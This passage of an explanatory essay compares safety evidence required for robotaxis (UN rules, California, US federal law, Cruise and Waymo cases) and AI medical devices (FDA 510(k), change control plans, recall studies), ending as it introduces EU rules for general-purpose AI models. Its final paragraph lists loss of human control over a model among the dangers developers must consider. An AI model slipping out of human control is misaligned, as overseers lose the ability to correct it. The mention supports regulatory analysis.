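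The two UN texts have the same technical content but belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, whose members mostly approve each type of vehicle before sale. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a driverless vehicle produced in one member country can then go on sale in the others without further controls. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, Canada and China. That agreement has no such mutual recognition.

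Neither text binds manufacturers yet. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave notice that Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of member countries object within six months, so it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. The Global Technical Regulation takes effect only where a country writes it into its own law.

### What the UN rules require

Suppose a company wants approval for a robotaxi that drives on city streets at up to 50 kilometres an hour, day and night, but not in snow. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. The company must describe them in detail, including the types of road, the weather and the other traffic, because every later safety claim applies only under these conditions.

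The company also needs a safety management system, the organisation and procedures through which it finds and controls hazards over the vehicle's life. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, says the system must cover development, production and use, with periodic internal and external audits. According to draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the approval authority should verify that the company's safety policy covers principles, responsibilities, evidence of commitment to safety and ways to engage staff in a safety culture. Checking whether staff follow this policy takes an auditor longer than confirming that it exists. The auditor could pick one near miss and trace who heard of it, who decided what to do, and which software version contains the correction.

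Much of the evidence about driving will come from simulation, because a computer can run a million pedestrian crossings, far more than a company could stage on a test track. The company has to show that its simulations are credible and that it understands their limits. For example, a simulated robotaxi might stop 3 metres short of a child who runs out from behind a van, while the real one stops only 1.8 metres short in the same scenario on the track. The simulation then overstates the margin by 1.2 metres, so any simulated near miss with a smaller margin than that could be a collision on the road. The authority has to judge whether the error stays that small in situations that nobody has staged, such as the same scenario in heavy rain.

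The safety case organises this material into claims, arguments and evidence. It has to show that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk, and the specific requirements under that claim are broad. One that Sidley quotes, for the automated driving system (ADS), is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The rules do not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe any technology.

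The authority can ask for demonstrations and further tests to check the safety case's claims. Thirty track runs without a failure would prove little by themselves, but they can test the company's predictions. If the company predicts the stopping point for each run and the robotaxi stops within half a metre of it every time, the authority has good reason to trust the simulation in similar situations. If several predictions are wrong, the authority has reason to doubt the results of the company's million simulated runs.

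After approval, the company must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them to the authority. Each vehicle must also record safety-related data in a standard format that outsiders can retrieve.

### Why the drafters used few pass/fail tests

Japan's representative said when presenting the drafts in March 2026 that they rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Gardner (2026) writes in *UN Automated Driving Regulation* that simulation, track tests and road data are combined because automated driving is too complex for any single method to be sufficient.

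As with AI benchmarks, passing one test is also weak evidence that a vehicle will pass another. A robotaxi that yields to a cyclist on a dry road may not yield to one who is pushing her bicycle. If the test scenes were published, companies could train for them. Some pass/fail tests would still be useful as a minimum, since a vehicle that fails to stop for a pedestrian in daylight can be rejected without further analysis.

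Without a fixed pass mark, two authorities can read the same safety case and disagree. Such disagreement matters most under Regulation No. 185, because other member countries have to accept the approving authority's decision. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to countries that receive an approved vehicle, and the United Kingdom replied that it applied only to the authority that grants the approval. A receiving country may therefore have nobody who can evaluate the safety case, and a manufacturer has a reason to apply where it expects the least scrutiny.

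A guidance document is meant to make authorities' judgements more consistent, but it adds no obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists it for possible adoption in March 2027. If Regulation No. 185 enters into force in January as planned, the first applicants and authorities will have to work from a draft of the guidance.

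### The competent and careful driver

The rules require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats this driver as a general concept. The manufacturer explains how it has applied the concept. It can combine several methods, and no particular method is required.

One method compares the system with a model of a human driver. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. A model driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, stops after about 24 metres. One who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs about 35 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 29 kilometres an hour. If the robotaxi also hits the pedestrian at that speed, it fails against the quicker model and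 matches the slower one. Both reaction times are defensible for a human, so the authority needs to know why the manufacturer chose its figure.

A comparison of behaviour tests whether the system does what careful drivers do, such as slowing down beside a row of parked cars before anyone appears. The test covers situations in which a quick reaction comes too late, but somebody has to decide which habits count as careful.

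Manufacturers can also use crash statistics, and here the word "careful" makes a large difference. Kalra and Paddock's average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles includes the deaths that drunk and reckless drivers cause. Suppose such drivers account for 5 per cent of the miles and 40 per cent of the deaths. The rate for everyone else is then

1.09 × 0.6 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.69 deaths per 100 million miles.

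A robotaxi fleet with a rate of 0.9 would be safer than the average driver and still miss the benchmark. Under the draft guidance, manufacturers should select, process and interpret such data appropriately, so it is up to the authority to notice when a company has compared its vehicles with the wrong drivers.

### What California's test miles prove

California requires both a safety case and a minimum number of test miles. According to the state Department of Motor Vehicles' announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test first with a safety driver and then without one before applying to deploy its vehicles commercially. Each test phase takes at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

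The 3/n rule for failure-free tests shows how much those miles could prove if they were all crash-free. Kalra and Paddock put the American average at about 190 reported crashes and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

| Miles without a crash | Upper bound on crashes per 100 million miles | Compared with the human rate of reported crashes | Compared with the human rate of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
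| 50,000 (one phase, light vehicle) | 5,990 | 32 times | 5,500 times |
| 100,000 (both phases, light vehicle) | 3,000 | 16 times | 2,750 times |
| 500,000 (one phase, heavy vehicle) | 599 | 3.2 times | 550 times |
| 1,000,000 (both phases, heavy vehicle) | 300 | 1.6 times | 275 times |

A light vehicle that crashes ten times as often as the average human driver would still have a 39 per cent chance of completing a 50,000-mile phase without a reported crash. The rows that add the two phases together also overstate the evidence from testing. A safety driver prevents some crashes in the first phase, so those miles reflect the performance of the driver and the software together, and the software usually changes before the second phase. The human averages cover all kinds of vehicles and roads, which makes the comparison rougher for trucks.

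The miles driven in a phase are useful for finding common faults. If a robotaxi blocks a junction once every 5,000 miles, a 50,000-mile phase should produce about ten examples. Evidence about rare and severe crashes has to come from other parts of the safety case, mainly hazard analysis, simulation, the design of the backup systems and the company's record elsewhere.

Covington, a law firm, reports that the safety case must address at least 14 safety areas and that the DMV will evaluate its substance, with outside technical help if it chooses. The DMV can permit deployment only if the manufacturer has done enough testing to satisfy it that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". The rules do not define that term, so neither an applicant nor a resident who thinks the DMV has been too lenient can know in advance how safe a system must be.

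Manufacturers also do not have to give the DMV all the evidence behind a safety case. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, a manufacturer submits a comprehensive description of its safety case and explains how the evidence supports it. The DMV considers the full evidence potentially "highly technical and voluminous", which is an understandable concern for a state agency that also issues driving licences. But an official who reads that a braking test succeeded may not learn how many earlier versions failed it, and confirmation bias would be hardest to detect in a description written by the applicant.

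The DMV made a better choice when it abolished disengagement reports, in which companies counted every time a test vehicle left autonomous mode. It concluded that the counts offered no meaningful safety insights because they included routine and precautionary interventions. The counts also gave companies a reason to discourage cautious test drivers from taking over. Companies now report system failures that affect driving, along with immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled.

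A manufacturer needs a modified permit to make any of seven specified changes, such as to the level of automation or the days of operation, and getting one can require more miles and an updated safety case. Since July 2026, police have also been able to send a manufacturer a notice when its vehicle appears to break a traffic law. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. The DMV can then restrict where, how fast or in what weather a fleet drives instead of banning it.

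### Self-certification under federal law

Outside California, the evidence a company must provide depends largely on the state, because the federal government does not approve vehicles before sale. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover areas such as brakes, lights and crash protection. As of March 2026, according to Sidley, federal law did not regulate automated driving as such. A manufacturer can therefore correctly certify a robotaxi without evidence that its software recognises cyclists.

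| | UN Regulation No. 185 | California | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision before use | A national authority approves the vehicle type | The DMV issues permits for testing and deployment | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles |
| Safety case | Required | Required, as a comprehensive description | Voluntary self-assessment |
| Numerical requirement for driving | None | Minimum test miles, but no maximum crash rate | None |
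| Evidence from the road | Monitoring, incident reports and recorded data | Regular data reports and police notices | Crash reports, defect investigations and recalls |

For years, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, has invited companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments. Covington notes that NHTSA neither approves nor comments on them, and that companies have tended to submit general descriptions of their products.

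The United States voted for the Global Technical Regulation in June 2026, but the vote changes little by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own adoption process but can give notice that it cannot incorporate the text. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the regulation into federal rules. One obstacle is that federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective. A rule such as "stop within 70 metres" is, but "drive like a competent and careful person" probably isn't unless NHTSA also defines how to measure it.

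NHTSA is instead working on guidance. Its plan of October 2026 includes possible chapters on safety cases and safety management systems (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). NHTSA has also examined how 81 of the existing standards apply to unconventional designs, because a rule written for a human driver can obstruct a vehicle that has none (*Technical Translation Research*, 2025). The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace state rules with a federal framework.

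State officials, through the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026), have asked for more, urging NHTSA to require safety cases and approval before deployment, with independent review and public summaries. Of these measures, independent review would do the most to address the weakness in California's arrangement, because a reviewer with access to the underlying tests could check whether the description is accurate.

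Until something like this becomes law, NHTSA learns about automated driving mainly after vehicles are on the road. It requires companies to report certain crashes, and in 2026 it sought to renew that requirement in a form it describes as less burdensome and more focused on safety-critical information.

### Cruise's missing 20 feet

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had California's permission to carry paying passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

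Cruise explained in its November 2023 recall report that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The software was programmed to move the car out of traffic after a side impact. Pulling over is the usual way for a driverless car to reach a safe state, and in most collisions it protects other people on the road. But the safety argument for pulling over holds only if nobody is under the car, which the software could not reliably determine. Cruise corrected the software in 950 vehicles.

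The regulators also had trouble finding out what had happened. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. According to a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, Cruise's staff played a video at meetings with officials without explaining what it showed, although a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of it. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing both the danger of the vehicles and misrepresentation. Cruise later paid a federal civil penalty of $1.5 million. In November 2024, it admitted to filing a false report and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

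A safety case might have exposed the assumption about pulling over if someone had asked when that manoeuvre could itself cause harm, but it would not have made Cruise's reports honest. The recorder that the UN rules require could help an authority check such reports, since its data would probably show that the vehicle moved again after the impact. The authority would not have to rely on the company's wording or internet connection, though it would have to request the data and know how to read it.

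### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has the longest driverless record in the United States. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's vehicles had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and 200 million by February 2026.

Among the studies that *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reviews, the largest comparison of Waymo's crashes with human driving is by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, published in Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025. They sorted the crashes that Waymo had reported to NHTSA over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, into eleven types. They compared the rate of each type with human crash rates for similar vehicles and roads in the same places. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where the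 rate of crashes with a reported injury was 96 per cent lower than the human benchmark (95 per cent confidence interval, 87 to 99 per cent). No type of crash was significantly more common than in the human benchmark.

This is strong evidence about injury crashes. The effect is far too large to be chance, and only enormous errors in the benchmark could explain it. The benchmark could be wrong because human drivers don't report some minor crashes, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing. Insurance data avoid part of that problem because they count claims. A comparison over 25.3 million miles found that Waymo's vehicles had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were nearly the same against recent cars with modern driver assistance. However, the insurance studies are only partly independent, since some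 of the same Waymo researchers worked on them.

The comparison supports much weaker conclusions about deaths. At Kalra and Paddock's rate, average American drivers would be involved in about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would be unremarkable. If Waymo's software had caused no deaths in 200 million miles, the upper bound on its death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, still above the human average of 1.09. Waymo also changed its software many times along the way, which weakens even that bound. Nearly all of these miles were driven in and around San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, which have mild winters, so they provide little direct evidence about icy streets.

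### The school buses

American drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes red lights or extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo vehicle driving around such a bus. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six.

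After updating its software, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December 2025, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). The defect could cause a vehicle to slow down or stop for a school bus and then pass it. Waymo told NHTSA that it had corrected the defect in every affected vehicle by 17 November.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the date Waymo considered the problem solved. NHTSA will examine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

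These incidents would not show up in a crash comparison. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* notes that Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. A fleet can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still drive around buses in a way that will eventually kill a child, even if no child has been hit so far. An authority that reviewed only crash rates would have no reason to ask how the fleet behaves around buses.

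The new finding does not prove that the correction failed completely. Suppose NHTSA counted 10 incidents before the update and 20 after it. If Waymo's vehicles met twice as many stopped buses after the update, the incident rate per bus stayed the same and the update achieved nothing. If they met eight times as many, the rate fell by three-quarters. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the public cannot see the total count, and that count would not settle the matter without the number of stopped buses the vehicles met.

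Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is some evidence of improvement, but a citation requires someone to catch the violation, and schools are closed for much of the summer.

A safety case for the updated software would need a claim that the vehicle stays stopped until the bus withdraws its arm and turns off its lights. Waymo could test that claim with a parked bus. At one trial a minute, 2,995 trials without a failure would take about 50 hours. They would support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, provided they varied the road layout, the light and the children's positions as much as real streets do. Federal law did not require Waymo to show NHTSA such a test before it declared the correction complete.

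## Clearing medical AI by comparison with earlier devices

Unlike NHTSA, the FDA reviews many products before anyone can sell them. It has cleared 1,357 AI devices (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026), 78 per cent of them for radiology. For most, the manufacturer had to show that the device was as safe and effective as an earlier one, which is easier than showing that it helps patients.

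### Three routes to the American market

American law sorts medical devices into three classes by how much regulatory control they need. Elastic bandages are in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II, and replacement heart valves in Class III. A new device that needs FDA review starts in Class III unless the manufacturer can justify a lower class.

| Route | Devices that use it | What the manufacturer has to show |
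|---|---|---|
| 510(k), named after a section of the law | Devices similar to one already on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one |
| De Novo | New kinds of device that do not need the strictest controls | General rules, and any special rules for that kind of device, give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | Most Class III devices | The device's own evidence gives reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |

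In 2005, the FDA let 3,148 devices onto the market through 510(k) and granted premarket approval to 32, according to the US Supreme Court in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008). De Novo is for devices with no earlier device to compare with. Once the FDA has put such a device in Class I or II, later manufacturers can compare their own devices with it.

An application for premarket approval must include full reports of all studies of the device's safety and effectiveness that the manufacturer knows of or reasonably should know of. This helps protect against confirmation bias. If a manufacturer tested twenty designs of the factory-press camera and only one succeeded, it would have to report the other nineteen as well. The FDA weighs risk against benefit, so an approved device can still be high-risk. Under a related exemption, the agency allowed a heart pump for children with failing hearts although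 fewer than half of the children who used it survived.

### A fracture detector goes through 510(k)

Suppose a company has trained a neural network to mark suspected wrist fractures on adults' X-rays. Doctors in emergency departments look at each image and can consult the marks.

The company first chooses an earlier device, which the FDA calls a predicate. It picks an older program that marks wrist fractures using hand-written rules. According to the FDA's guidance on this route, *The 510(k) Program* (2014), any legally marketed Class I or II device can serve as a predicate. The law excludes devices that the FDA has removed from the market or that a court has found to be adulterated or misbranded. The company does not have to choose a good program.

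The company then has to show that both programs have the same intended use, meaning the same general purpose. This step is easy because both help doctors find broken wrists, but it would be harder if the company also wanted to cover children, whose growing bones contain gaps that can look like fractures. The FDA's list of changes that deserve particular attention includes a new patient population and a move from diagnosing patients to screening people without symptoms.

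The FDA next compares the devices' technology. Replacing hand-written rules with a neural network is a significant design change, so the agency asks whether it raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer replaces a mechanical tool for dissecting embryos with an electrical one, such as a laser. The new tool fails the comparison because its heat could harm the embryo, which was not a concern with the mechanical tool. Both fracture programs can miss a fracture or mark a healthy bone, so a reviewer could reasonably conclude that they raise the same questions. A critic could answer that a neural network may fail on a make of X-ray machine absent from its training data, which is much less of a concern with hand-written rules. The FDA says in its guidance that it rarely rejects a device at this step.

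Finally, the company submits performance data. By law, the FDA may request only the minimum information it needs to decide on equivalence. Its reviewers first consider whether a technical description is enough, then laboratory tests, then animal studies where relevant, and they request clinical data if all of these are insufficient. In 2014, the FDA's Office of Device Evaluation requested clinical data for fewer than 10 per cent of submissions. That figure excludes radiology, which a different office reviewed. Under the guidance, software that analyses a patient's anatomy may need testing on patients.

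For the fracture detector, the company might run the program on 1,000 stored X-rays, 300 of which show a fracture. The program finds 264 of the 300, or 88 per cent, and wrongly marks 10 per cent of the healthy wrists. In its published results, the older program found 258 of another 300 fractures, or 86 per cent, with the same rate of false marks. The new program looks slightly better, though with samples of this size it could be anywhere from about 3 percentage points worse to 7 points better. If the reviewer accepts the comparison, the FDA clears the device.

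### What equivalence leaves unproved

The 88 per cent does not show whether patients benefit. Suppose 10,000 people with sore wrists come to emergency departments, and 1,000 of them have a fracture. Doctors find 900 of the fractures without the program. The program marks 880, but only 20 of those are among the 100 that doctors miss. If doctors act on every correct mark, 20 more patients get the right treatment.

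The program leaves 120 fractures unmarked, including 40 that doctors would have found alone. If doctors come to rely on the marks and overlook half of those 40, the gain disappears. The program also marks 900 healthy wrists. If doctors believe one false mark in 20, another 45 people wear a cast they don't need. The new program would still be equivalent to the older one if both had this effect on doctors.

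Small losses can also add up over several generations of devices. Suppose reviewers treat a difference of 3 percentage points as too small to matter. Five successive programs, each 3 points worse than its predicate, would lower the detection rate from 86 to 71 per cent, although no single comparison would show a large loss. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared* makes a related criticism, that gaps in evidence can pass from one device to the next because many predicates never had rigorous clinical validation.

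The food and drug lawyer Jeffrey Shapiro, in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, defends 510(k) as the right approach for most devices. His case is strong for a product such as a wheelchair. Engineers understand how wheelchairs fail, and decades of use have shown how earlier models affect patients, so a careful comparison lets reviewers apply that experience to a new model. The FDA can also write special controls for a type of device, including performance standards and monitoring after sale. AI programs are harder to compare because two neural networks with the same score may fail on different patients. The earlier device used for comparison is also often a recent program that has seen little use.

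### Medtronic in the Supreme Court

Two lawsuits against the device maker Medtronic show what a company can say about its product after each route. In October 1982, Medtronic notified the FDA that it planned to sell a new pacemaker lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. The following month, the FDA found the lead substantially equivalent to earlier devices. Lora Lohr received a pacemaker with this lead in 1987. The pacemaker failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery.

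In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), Medtronic argued that federal law barred Lohr from suing over the device's design, because states may not add their own safety requirements to federal ones. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. It quoted a lower court's description of 510(k) as "focused on equivalence, not safety" and pointed out that if the earlier device was dangerous, the later one might be too. In its letter clearing the device, the FDA had warned Medtronic not to present the clearance as official approval. The Court also cited figures from 1987, when a 510(k) review took 20 hours on average and a premarket approval review took 1,200.

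The second case, *Riegel*, involved a balloon catheter with premarket approval. In 1996, a doctor used it to widen Charles Riegel's artery, although the label advised against using it in arteries like his. The doctor inflated it to 10 atmospheres, above its limit of eight, and it burst. The Court held that federal law barred the family's claims that the catheter was unsafe under New York law. It wrote that premarket approval "is federal safety review". The FDA had examined that particular catheter and required the manufacturer, Medtronic, to make it almost exactly as approved, so a jury applying a different standard would have added a requirement.

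Under the two decisions, a manufacturer with better evidence can get more protection from lawsuits. Premarket approval gives considerable protection, while a manufacturer that has only shown equivalence may have to defend its design in court. Special controls could complicate this for some AI devices, since a detailed federal rule for one type of device looks more like the requirements in *Riegel* than the general ones in *Lohr*.

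Critics of 510(k) often quote *Lohr*, which describes a weaker procedure than today's. Congress defined substantial equivalence by statute in 1990, eight years after the FDA cleared Lohr's pacemaker lead. If a new device's technology differs significantly from that of a legally marketed predicate, the manufacturer must now show that the new device is as safe and effective. The FDA accordingly maintains that safety and effectiveness underlie every 510(k) decision, but it acknowledges that the standard is comparative and that the agency relies partly on its earlier judgement of the predicate. The fracture detector could meet this stricter test without benefiting patients.

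### Approving updates in advance

A company that retrains its fracture detector on new images may have to submit a new 510(k), because a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires one. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews planned updates along with the device, and the manufacturer can later release them without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

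The FDA described these plans in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and reissued the guidance in August 2025. Healthcare Dive reports that the agency has authorised plans under all three routes.

A plan contains a list of specific changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The fracture detector's plan might allow retraining on images from new makes of X-ray machine if the updated program finds at least 85 per cent of fractures and wrongly marks at most 10 per cent of healthy wrists. Changes must stay within the device's intended use, and the FDA expects few changes to the patients or diseases the device covers, so extending the detector to children would probably need a new submission.

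The FDA recommends that the protocol specify the following evidence:

- Test images that the developers have kept separate from the training data, generally from different hospitals, and that represent the patients who will use the device.
- A reliable method for establishing the correct answer for each image, such as agreement among several radiologists.
- Performance measures, statistical tests and pass marks that the company sets in advance.
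- A comparison of each update with both the previous version and the original device.
- A commitment to record a failed update and not release it, unless the cause of the failure turns out to have nothing to do with the plan and the update passes a new test.
- Procedures for informing users and, where appropriate, monitoring the device in real use.

Comparing each update with the original prevents small losses from adding up unnoticed. If every update were 1 percentage point worse than the last, the tenth would be 10 points below the original, and the comparison would show the loss. The chain of predicates in 510(k) has no such fixed baseline.

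A plan can still fail if the company keeps retraining until a program passes by luck. On a test with 300 fractures, a program that really finds only 82 per cent of them has about a 10 per cent chance of reaching the 85 per cent pass mark, and each new attempt gives the company another chance to pass. A good plan would limit the number of attempts, or require fresh test images and a stricter pass mark after each failure.

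Wrong answers in the data are harder to detect. If the company takes its correct answers from hospital records, and doctors at those hospitals already use the program, some fractures it misses will appear in the records as healthy wrists. The company would then train the next version to miss them and count each miss as correct in the test. This is a common-cause failure of the program and its test. Having radiologists label the test images without seeing the program's marks would reduce the problem.

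The FDA also relies on the manufacturer to apply the plan honestly. It does not intend to review again whether updates made under a plan were adequate, although the manufacturer should summarise them in its next submission. An update that departs from the plan will generally make the device illegal to sell, but somebody has to discover the departure. Records of updates are part of the manufacturer's quality system, and since 2 February 2026 the FDA's rules for these systems have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. As with EN 18286 in Europe, an auditor can use that standard to check whether the company recorded and approved an update, but not whether 85 per cent was a sensible pass mark.

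A competitor that uses the fracture detector as its predicate must compare its own program with the version the FDA originally cleared, not a version later updated under the plan. If updates have raised the detection rate from 88 to 94 per cent, a new program that detects 88 per cent of fractures can still qualify as equivalent, even though it is worse than the version hospitals are using.

### What studies of cleared devices found

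*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the clinical evidence in the public records of AI devices. About half of the devices had a reported clinical performance study, and the records for a quarter explicitly stated that none had been done. Most of the studies used existing data, and only 2 per cent involved a randomised trial. Fewer than a third gave separate results for men and women. Some manufacturers may have better unpublished evidence, but doctors cannot use it when choosing a device.

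*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024 to examine whether devices without reported validation were more likely to be recalled. Sixty devices (6.3 per cent) had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, which accounted for 109 recalls. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent confidence interval, 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device since 2020.

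They also found that 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. This comparison is weaker than it looks because many of the AI devices were new, so only their early recalls could have happened yet. If devices were equally likely to be recalled in each of their first five years, the first year would account for a fifth of the recalls over five years of follow-up, but half over two years.

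The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers. This is a weak rebuttal because the researchers took the recalls from the FDA's own public database.

A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), gives better grounds for caution. It followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time manufacturers had recalled 43 of them.

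| Group | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6 per cent) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8 per cent) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2 per cent) |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1 per cent) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1 per cent) |

Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled as devices with one. But combining software with hardware made an even larger difference, and a scanner can be recalled for a faulty cable. Ren and colleagues therefore used a model that accounted for many characteristics. For a typical radiology device that combined software and hardware and had no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of recall within a year was 4.9 per cent without a clinical study and 3.7 per cent with one. The uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely. Devices with missing information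 had 1.39 times the recall risk of devices with a study, but the 95 per cent range ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference.

Part of the threefold difference may therefore come from hardware, which Lee, Kramer and colleagues did not adjust for directly. The newer study included only 43 recalled devices, and its statistical method by design pulls uncertain effects towards zero, so it doesn't show that clinical evidence is irrelevant. The two studies also cover many of the same devices, so they don't independently confirm each other. Together they give moderate evidence that devices without clinical studies have more recalls, and weak evidence that the missing studies are the reason.

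### Whether recalls show that surveillance works

Defenders of the FDA's system can argue that a recall is a success, because somebody noticed a defect and the manufacturer acted on it. A company that monitors its devices carefully will find more faults than one that does not. This could partly explain why companies listed on the stock exchange made 53 per cent of the devices in the JAMA Health Forum study but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. Lee, Kramer and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too early. Listed companies may also sell more devices and employ more people to investigate complaints, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

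The argument is weaker where correction is slow. At the end of that study, 108 of the 182 recalls remained unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. In the newer study, the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. A device that doctors use on 100 patients a day would have reached 45,800 people by then.

Reports from users and manufacturers gave only partial warning of recalls. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database of adverse events and manufacturers' mandatory safety notices in Europe. Of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources, half had been recalled. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither source. Their manufacturers may have found the faults themselves, which would be a good sign, or users may not have reported them. In Europe, medical-device law governs these products, and the AI Act's requirements will also apply from August 2028.

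Recalls are also much better at catching obvious faults than missed findings. Hospital staff notice when a scanner overheats or a program crashes, but they may never learn that a program failed to mark a fracture. Suppose an emergency department sees 14 wrist fractures a week, and the share of them that the program marks falls from 88 to 80 per cent. The number missed rises from fewer than two a week to nearly three, and nobody would notice unless the hospital compared the program's marks with later diagnoses. A device with no recalls may therefore still be failing in a way that nobody measures.

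Lee, Kramer and colleagues propose that the FDA require manufacturers to test devices on new patients before clearance, or grant clearances that lapse without confirming data. For the fracture detector, the second option is more practical. If the program raises the share of fractures that doctors find from 90 to 92 per cent, a trial would need about 3,200 patients with fractures in each group, one with the program and one without, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. If one patient in ten has a fracture, the trial would need about 64,000 patients in total. A single emergency department that X-rays 20 wrists a day would take almost nine years to see that many, but a hundred such departments could do it in about a month. A manufacturer is far more likely to have a hundred hospitals using its program after clearance than before.

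## Frameworks and risk reports for general-purpose AI models

A fracture detector has one task, and a hospital can count the fractures it misses. A large language model can write code, answer medical questions and carry out tasks online, and nobody can list all its uses in advance. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have therefore relied mainly on management rules for the most capable models. These rules require the developer to write a plan for dealing with the most serious dangers, apply it to each new model and report the result.

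A law of this type can separately require a company to publish its plan and results, follow the plan, and keep the risk below some level. A company can publish its plan and follow it fully even if the plan permits far too much risk.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model in the EU has some duties, such as writing technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties for providers of these models: evaluate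 the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model physically and digitally secure. Article 55 sets no numerical threshold for any of these duties.

Much of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Companies that sign the code must always consider four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; manipulation of large populations or powerful people; and loss of human control over a model.

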